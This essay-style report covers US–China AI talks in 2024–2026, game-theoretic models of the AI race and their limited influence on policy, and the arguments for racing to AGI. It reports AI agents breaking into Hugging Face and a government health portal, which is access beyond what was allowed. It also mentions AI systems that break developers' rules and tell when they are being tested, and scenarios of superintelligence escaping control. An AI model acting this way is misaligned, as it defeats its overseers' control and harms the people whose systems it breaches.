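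At their next meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official statements would still allow AI to help detect an incoming missile, for example, so they were narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement included no inspections. It was probably easy to reach because neither leader wanted a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and because it didn't slow down anyone's AI research.

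Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but said it didn't seem particularly interested.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

American officials changed their minds about talking to China after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May 2026. But suspicion remained. In April the White House had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, though it didn't accuse China's government of approving them.

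Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also set up a trade board, but limited it to "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that this seems to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls out of the bargaining. The two governments could therefore discuss the dangers of AI, but not alongside the restrictions that mattered most to China.

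Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. A few days earlier, Trump had dismissed calls for AI guardrails, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The two governments nevertheless agreed on a regular dialogue and an emergency channel. The table compares the White House's account, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), with China's account in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

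| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" (SI) | Uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement on a new term |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

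The American name for the dialogue is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The dialogue isn't a negotiation about whether to build AI far beyond human ability.

Neither account explains which incidents a government would have to report. Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested some. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents.

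An emergency channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it does little to make either developer more careful beforehand, because it doesn't slow development or penalise haste. Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls, thought the modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, since China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

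Trump and Xi described the competition differently. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records Xi as saying that the two countries might compete in AI but could "cooperate even more" and shouldn't guard against each other. According to the summary in *US-China talks* (Financial Express), he described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not a contest of winners and losers. That position suits China, which is behind. The day after the visit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September, when he signed the White House accord with AI companies, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

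### What came out of Shenzhen

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rules require a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rules took effect on the day of the meeting, and China threatened countermeasures.

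At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. China's official summary of the meeting left out the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

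Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that this was a shift for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. But at the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reported that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

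Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, more specifically, that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which would extend the Lima agreement well beyond nuclear weapons. This is the American account. Xi's remarks, as summarised in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), are about human control of AI in general.

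Bessent's wording is also ambiguous, because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an operation. The difference matters to both countries' armed forces, and the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier.

Bessent argued that the military agreement had nothing to do with the AI race, in which "we must stay ahead". He is right that a country can keep humans in charge of its weapons and still develop AI as fast as it likes, so the agreement removes none of the pressure to hurry.

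Bessent argued for staying ahead on the grounds that Chinese models were dangerous and American laboratories offered the best defence against them. This argument has some merit, because a leading laboratory can find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. But he also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Bessent's argument leaves out the main danger in the race models, which is that the laboratories defending the country could themselves cause the harm.

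American chip policy doesn't fully follow the race logic either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, under licence. Trump suggested that they might get Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. He argued that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". That is a reasonable commercial argument, but selling the chips would be a strange risk if the winner of the race really would take everything.

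The September agreements had also made little visible progress. Both governments had said in September that they would establish an incident channel. By the Shenzhen summit, they had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, according to The Straits Times, but its scope was still unclear. Bessent had said before the trip that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but the announcements afterwards didn't mention one.

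Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have to finalise tariff cuts, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. By 21 November neither government had announced what the joint guardrails would contain or when they would negotiate them.

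## Did race modelling dwindle, and why did it have little effect on policy?

Race modelling didn't dwindle, although it has always been a small field. Researchers produced few new models in 2023 and 2024 but have since produced them faster than ever. The part of the field around Oxford, where it began, did shrink. Policymakers have hardly ever used the models.

### How many models are there?

Modellers' literature reviews allow a rough count of race models. The most useful reviews are by Emery-Xu and colleagues, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study. The count should also include three other recent works. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds private regulators to the copying models of Han and colleagues. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines when one of two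 rivals would move early to forestall the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, considers sabotage and pre-emptive strikes.

The table covers works that specify players, choices and payoffs mathematically for a race to develop AI or a similar technology. Each work appears once, under the date of its first known draft. The table excludes experiments and prose arguments.

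| Years | New models | Who built them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2018 | 1 | Armstrong and colleagues |
| 2019–2022 | 10 | Han and his co-authors (4), Trager and his co-authors (4), Naudé and Dimitri, Bova and colleagues |
| 2023–2024 | 2 | Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager; *Both eyes open* |
| 2025–September 2026 | 7 | RAND (2), Fudenberg and Koh (2), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* |

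That is about 2.5 models a year from 2019 to 2022, one a year in 2023 and 2024, and four a year since. The numbers are so small that two or three missed papers could account for the dip in 2023 and 2024. Reviewers also tend to overlook work outside their own discipline. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites nine works on the dynamics of AI development and regulation, but still describes them as "an emerging body of work". In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues called their own literature "small but growing". Even four models a year is very few compared with the thousands of papers published at a single large machine-learning conference.

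The newcomers come from several fields and institutions. Fudenberg and Koh are economists at MIT and Columbia, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* was written mostly by philosophers, and RAND has set up a centre on the geopolitics of AGI. The newcomers also include scholars of war such as James Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war is a standard starting point for models of conflict. He contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND.

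The players in the models have also changed. In 2013 they were anonymous "teams", but Root models the United States and China by name. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* justifies using only two players partly by pointing to the race between those countries. The race narrative seems to have influenced the models more than the reverse.

### Do policymakers cite the models?

Holland Michel (2023) reviewed national AI strategies, bills and other policy documents in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute. He identified the race between states as one of four assumptions that had gone "particularly unchallenged in policy documentation". He cited a study of eight Nordic strategy documents, almost all of which mentioned a first-mover advantage. Race modellers treat this advantage as a variable, but governments usually treat it as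 a fact. When discussing the risks of racing, he cited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about race rhetoric but none of the formal models.

China's 2017 AI plan and the Trump administration's *Winning the Race* don't cite a race model either. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission offered none in support of its proposed Manhattan Project for AGI.

Modellers, by contrast, often cite policymakers. Stafford and colleagues cite China's plan and the National Security Commission's report as evidence of a dangerous race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Putin's remark about ruling the world to illustrate how large the prize might be. Fudenberg and Koh open their latest paper with Amodei's call to pace the frontier, published twelve days earlier.

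Some of the most relevant work was also hard for an official to use. In 2022, Trager and his co-authors wrote three drafts on races between states, all marked not for citation. A journal published one of them, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), in November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, under a new title that no longer mentioned AI.

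RAND has tried harder to reach policymakers. Abraham and colleagues wrote *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explicitly for them, and RAND promoted the study in a newsletter for "policy people". But nobody in government commissioned it. RAND's centre initiated the study and paid for it from RAND's income and donations.

### Advice that depends on unmeasured quantities

A policymaker who did consult the models would often find only conditional answers. In the RAND model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to safety. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* when AGI arrives.

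Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and that a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of coming first. Accelerating then raises its chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2. If *c* is less than 2, each country accelerates whatever its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 2, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. If accelerating alone raises the chance of coming first to only 55%, the threshold for *c* falls to 0.5.

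The first case calls for penalties, while inspections might be enough in the second. But nobody knows how much harm a hastily built AGI would do, or how much haste improves the odds of winning the race.

Other models have the same difficulty:

| Unknown quantity | How it changes the advice | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisiveness | Making capabilities public reduces the danger if decisiveness is low, but increases it if decisiveness is high (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | The results of many past races, with each competitor's performance beforehand |
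| Enmity | A laggard that catches up can make the race safer if enmity is high, but more dangerous if it is moderate (Stafford and colleagues) | How leaders would compare a rival's safe success with a disaster |
| Risk of a setback | In a short race, regulation helps at moderate risk but can do harm at low risk (Han and colleagues) | Accident rates for systems that nobody has built |
| Time until AGI | Future rewards can sustain cooperation if AGI is probably far off, but do less if it is close (Abraham and colleagues) | Reliable forecasts of when AGI will arrive |

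Decisiveness, for example, would be hard to estimate from past races. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if decisiveness is 5 and 88% of the time if it is 10. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, publishing capabilities is safer at 5 and more dangerous at 10. By a standard statistical calculation (5% significance and 80% power), telling these two values apart would take about 60 past races, each with the same known lead, and there aren't that many comparable races to study.

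Modellers sometimes use surveys to fill in missing numbers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, citing a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as human extinction. Getting from these answers to 15% requires a further judgement by the modellers. The survey also can't show how a government would weigh losing control of AI against losing the race, which is the model's key variable. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence that the paper defends as feasible.

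Holland Michel found that many governments use international AI indexes to track their progress, and Poland adopted a top-ten ranking as a goal. One index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives equal weight to whether a country has a national AI strategy and to the share of its people who use the internet. Such indexes show a government whether it is ahead of its neighbours, but they don't measure enmity, decisiveness or the chance of disaster.

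Modellers also disagree about which game best describes the race. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Even a simple experiment can be a different game depending on the risk. In the one run by Fernández Domingos and Han, mutual recklessness leaves the players worse off only if the maximum risk of a setback is above about 13%.

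Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the lack of a standard model has held back research on technology races. Models may use different names for nearly the same thing, such as "enmity" and "winner's advantage", or the same name for different things, so their results are hard to combine.

The modellers report this sensitivity themselves. Stafford and colleagues say that most of their variables can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Officials may have ignored the models for this reason, but that is conjecture. Governments regularly use economic and climate models despite disputed inputs. It is also possible that officials never saw the race models.

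### Officials wanted rules, and researchers supplied them

After ChatGPT's release, officials needed to decide what to require of the companies building such systems. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences. The standards would include assessing a model's risks before release and letting outside experts examine it. Officials could turn most of these proposals into rules without deciding whether the race to AGI was a stag hunt.

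Some researchers who had studied AI competition turned to regulation. Brundage and Hadfield wrote with Askell in 2019 about cooperation between competing laboratories, and Trager co-wrote the models of races between states. All three later co-authored *Frontier AI Regulation*. The new work probably displaced some race modelling, which would fit the lull in 2023 and 2024, though none of the three seems to have given this as the reason.

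Race theory and regulation are compatible, since a rule that binds every developer is one way out of a race to the bottom. But a national rule doesn't bind foreign developers. When politicians began to object that regulation would help China, the researchers needed to answer the question that the race models had been built to study.

### People and institutions moved

Several authors also left academic research or were already outside it. Dafoe joined DeepMind, Askell moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Armstrong co-founded a company. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. For several years before that, the university's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from raising money or hiring.

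These moves are documented, but their effect on modelling is easy to exaggerate. The hiring freeze began in 2020, just as other groups were producing more models, and the institute closed more than a year after the lull began. Race research also continued at Oxford. Trager took a post at the university, whose AI Governance Initiative lists the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues among its publications.

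Researchers' moves to companies might have affected their influence more than their output. A researcher inside a company can advise the people who decide how fast to develop AI, but may not be free to publish that advice. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened, so this part of the explanation is conjecture.

### Did researchers avoid talking about a race?

Some researchers worried that describing AI as a race would help to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the best-known warning. Oxford Insights also acknowledged, in the 2019 edition of its index, that such indexes might "create a global race for AI". Holland Michel noticed that the sentence was missing from the next two editions.

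There is little evidence that this fear stopped anyone from building a model. Han and colleagues published a model a year and a half after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, and nine more followed by the end of 2022. The fear may have made some researchers less willing to promote their results to governments, but that is a guess.

If race modelling did dwindle, its decline may have done harm. Politicians adopted the language of a race anyway, often without the modellers' conclusion that racing can leave every competitor worse off.

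### Remedies that depend on rivals

Many of the models' recommendations, such as building trust, sharing knowledge or holding back together, require cooperation between governments. Officials have often said that they don't expect rivals to cooperate. The National Security Commission doubted that Russia and China would obey a ban on autonomous weapons, and Vance wondered whether China would pause if the United States did. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have reinforced this view by producing no binding rules on autonomous weapons. Holland Michel attributes this partly to several states' fear that such rules would hold back their own technology.

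Officials' documented doubts about cooperation only partly explain why the models had little effect on policy. Naudé and Dimitri recommended taxes and public procurement, which a government can use at home, but policymakers gave those results no more attention. Researchers have also spent years studying how to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even when both countries would benefit from cooperation, it will need reliable ways to share information and verify promises. An official who thinks cooperation is unrealistic today might therefore have a reason to fund better verification.

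### War games and written scenarios

Officials could also learn about race dynamics without any mathematics. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise developed by Shahar Avin and colleagues, participants play governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choosing what to research, whether to share it and how to respond to one another. In a 2024 paper based on 43 games over four years, the organisers reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players could reach these conclusions, which were similar to the modellers', by making the decisions themselves.

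*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells the story of an American company whose Chinese rival is only months behind. The company finds signs that its AI can't be trusted and must decide whether to slow down. In one of the two endings it carries on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. The company's dilemma resembles the one in the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which a small lead leaves little room for caution.

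In the interview in which he wondered about a pause, Vice President Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. That is better evidence of high-level attention than exists for any race model. It doesn't prove that the paper's scenario replaced the models, because Vance might not have read them anyway.

A story is easier to remember than a formula, but harder to test. A reader of *AI 2027* can't easily find out what would happen if the Chinese company were two years behind, whereas a modeller can change one number and solve the game again. The results of a war game also depend on the players and the organisers' judgement about which actions succeed. The organisers of Intelligence Rising already thought AI races were dangerous, so their games, though useful for training, are weak independent evidence of that danger.

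### What the modellers say in their defence

Modellers don't claim to predict numbers. Han and colleagues argued in 2019 that a model was necessary because there wasn't enough data on AI races. Abraham and colleagues say that their simple model helps policymakers distinguish dangers in the technology itself from dangers created by incentives. Better engineering can reduce the technical dangers, while an agreement between countries might reduce those created by incentives.

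A model can also expose an assumption that sounds like a fact. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The argument works only if a country would want to race even when its rival held back. Critics can ask whether this condition is true once somebody states it, but a politician who says that America must win never has to state it.

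Abraham and colleagues go further and call their model "mathematically neutral". Only the algebra is neutral, because they assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and that acceleration improves a country's chance of coming first. They admit that changing these assumptions could change the result, and list at least ten possible revisions. For example, a small accident might provoke a public backlash that slows the hastier country, or the country that comes second might benefit from the first one's work.

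The models' ideas may also have spread without citation. Bostrom described the 2013 model in *Superintelligence*, which was widely read at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's 2018 Charter expressed concern about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions", the same danger as in that model. Jason Matheny, whom Abraham and colleagues thank for supporting their study, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, served on the National Security Commission and advised the Biden White House on technology before becoming RAND's president. These links make some influence plausible, but they don't show that a model changed anyone's decision. People can also work out without a model that competitors cut corners.

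### The nuclear comparison

Root compares the new AGI models with game theory in the early nuclear age. RAND was central to both. Researchers there devised the prisoner's dilemma, and the economist Thomas Schelling spent a year there before publishing *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. Schelling argued that rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster, and that each is safer if neither can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. He advised the Kennedy administration, and similar thinking helped justify the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

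Historians disagree about how much of this influence came from game theory. Schelling used simple games, but he made his most influential arguments in ordinary language. Albert Wohlstetter's studies of vulnerable American bomber bases persuaded the Air Force to change its plans, and they relied on distances, costs and estimates of Soviet attacks. If formal models did little by themselves even then, their small effect on AI policy is less surprising.

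The nuclear strategists had advantages that the AI modellers lack. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's early work and wanted answers, whereas the first AGI race model came from a philosophy institute with no government client. Nuclear weapons already existed, so analysts could estimate their range and explosive power, while AGI modellers have to guess what the winner would gain. Governments also had strong reasons to listen after crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962, which led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline the following year. The US–China channel for AI incidents has a similar purpose, and the two governments began discussing it because of alarm about Mythos's hacking abilities rather than because of any race model.

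## Is the case for a US–China race to AGI well founded?

Politicians who say that America must win the AI race seldom explain what would happen if it lost. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained it at length in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Their argument depends on premises about China, superintelligence and what the leading country would do with its lead, and the evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

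### Why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. He thinks superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, when, he says, the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might find and disable that country's submarines and missile launchers before it could use them.

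He also fears what a dictator would do with superintelligence. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may rebel. Perfectly obedient robots would remove that danger, so a dictatorship could become permanent.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would make AI development safer. He expects developers to need extra time at critical moments, perhaps a six-month delay while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right, but a country with a two-month lead would have no margin. He calls the hope of an early safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it and quickly gain a decisive advantage. In his plan, once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

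The argument about using a lead to improve safety fits the 2013 model with public capabilities. The final offer fits less well with Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share anything. Aschenbrenner answers that the United States would still want to avoid a last-ditch attack by its rival.

Amodei called his version an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a RAND draft, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. Backed by a superior military, they would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke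 up. He has since called for democracies to slow down together, but he still wants them to stay ahead.

Both men could profit if governments accepted their arguments. Shortly after publishing, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, now manages more than $1.5 billion. Export controls hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. These interests are a good reason to check the men's premises, but they don't make the premises false.

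### Is China's government trying to build AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote one of the first warnings about race rhetoric, concluded in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He later wrote an article titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

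Chinese planning documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The "AI Plus" policy, which sets targets for the use of AI devices and agents, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The country's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't commit to a method. Transformer adds that the government hasn't brought computing power under central control, which a state AGI programme would need. This evidence is useful but not independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

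The computing evidence could also change once China links its data centres into a shared pool. The pool could be used to make AI cheaper for factories and hospitals, or for a single very large training run.

Chinese companies are more interested in AGI than the planners seem to be. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. But several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

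Some Americans suspect that China's public plans are a cover for a secret AGI program. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described the suspected ruse to the Los Angeles Times as a "fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most of the insiders the newspaper consulted believed that Beijing's guidance to companies reflects its real aims. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less sure that AGI is coming and will change everything. His former colleague Daniel Remler was less willing to believe that China wasn't interested in AGI.

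Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide a superintelligence project for long, because it would need many researchers and enormous amounts of electricity, chips and construction, all of which foreign intelligence services could watch. The same reasoning applies equally to a Chinese project.

The critics are therefore probably right about what the Chinese government is doing now. Their case is weaker if they mean that China isn't competing at all. China is in a kind of race, even if its goal isn't AGI. The Wall Street Journal found Beijing "gripped by the conviction" that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise.

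China's present aims don't refute Aschenbrenner, because he never said that China was already racing. He predicted that it would start once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", as AI companies' revenues soared and software began to do engineers' work. Much of what he expected to prompt this has since happened, but the most visible change in Chinese policy has been a push to spread AI through the economy. That counts somewhat against his prediction, though a government can change its policy much faster than a rival can prepare for the change.

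### How far behind is China?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were comparable only to models from second-tier American labs. One of these Chinese models roughly matched GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it. By November 2025 Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls, put the American lead at "months but not years". The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese models at that time ranked at or near the top in every task except search on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers.

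Each of these measures has limits. People who vote on chatbot answers may not notice a difference that matters in AI research or hacking. Public rankings also leave out unreleased systems that companies use internally. And a company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, so its scores may reflect how well it can copy other companies' advances rather than whether it could make its own. If American officials are right that Chinese companies do this on a large scale, the gap in released models understates the gap in the ability to make the next advance.

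Chips and money favour the United States more clearly. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that China could make AI chips at two to three times the American cost for the same performance. He thought China could afford this, because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre and much of what buyers pay Nvidia is profit. But he said nobody knew how many chips China could make. Quantity seems to have been a harder problem than cost, given the Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power.

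American investors put $104 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2025. In May 2026 Sheehan compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public. These figures exaggerate the difference in national effort, because they leave out large Chinese technology groups such as Alibaba and the Chinese government's spending on data centres and power. Still, Chinese AI companies have much less to spend on a single risky project.

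With a gap of months, critics of racing can't describe China as too far behind to matter, especially if AI begins to speed up its own development. But supporters have to explain how the United States would get the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner considered healthy. McGuire's estimate, made after three years of chip controls, was closer to the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no margin for safety.

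### Would the first to arrive gain a lasting advantage?

Two years of ordinary military research rarely decide a war, so Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison works only if superintelligence speeds up research enormously. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that speed, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the lead over Iraq, but a two-month lead would equal only 20 months. For a lead of a few months to be decisive, which Aschenbrenner considers plausible, progress would have to be many times faster than that.

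An army must also test new weapons, build them and train people to use them, unless robots do all of this. Unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. James Fearon, who studies war, argues that a nuclear power could defend its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It also requires a way to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Both researchers assume these conditions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

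They answer that a race would be hard to win safely even then. The rival would keep up if spies could steal the leader's work, and otherwise might attack the leader's data centres before it lost the ability to defend itself. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about such an attack, since it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

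Other critics reject the idea of a finish line. Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argues that the advantage will go to the country that uses AI most widely, not the one with a slightly better model. China's strategy would then be sensible, and the United States could fall behind economically even if it reached AGI first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, say both that the contest isn't a race and that it isn't worth running. These claims need separate support, because a real race might not be worth running.

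Most of the case for racing depends on the premise that the winner would gain a lasting advantage, which nobody has shown to be true or false. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says in its subtitle that neither country "can achieve true tech dominance", which is a confident claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Past technologies spread gradually, but AGI may not, because unlike them it could design its own successors.

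### Could the winner control what it built?

If the first superintelligence escaped human control, it wouldn't matter much who had built it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely such an escape is. They argue that it is more likely if, as the case for racing assumes, superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, because that would require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. Losing control would also do more harm, since a system able to defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too.

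This is a strong objection to anyone who claims AGI would give a decisive advantage and dismisses the danger. It works less well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts that the danger is serious and wants a lead partly for that reason.

The evidence about control is mixed. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly break their developers' rules and can often tell when they are being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043. But current systems are far weaker than the ones in dispute, and the survey answers are guesses. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that it didn't exist.

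A government could understand this danger and still race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if inspections could bring the chance that China builds one below 10%, holding back would be safer, even if the United States didn't fully trust China.

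This reasoning is why they call the race a stag hunt, but two payoffs in their example need to be swapped. Read in the usual order, the payoffs give 2 to a country that holds back while its rival builds and 0 to the rival, so holding back would always be better and there would be no dilemma. After the swap, the example works, and a country should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they set the value of mutual restraint at 10. If that value were 3, the threshold would be 50%.

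Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments care above all about survival. A government that badly wanted dominance might build AGI even if it knew its rival wouldn't, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is plausible, since the Trump administration says it wants "global dominance" in AI. They have shown that racing is a bad way to survive, but some governments may want dominance as well as survival.

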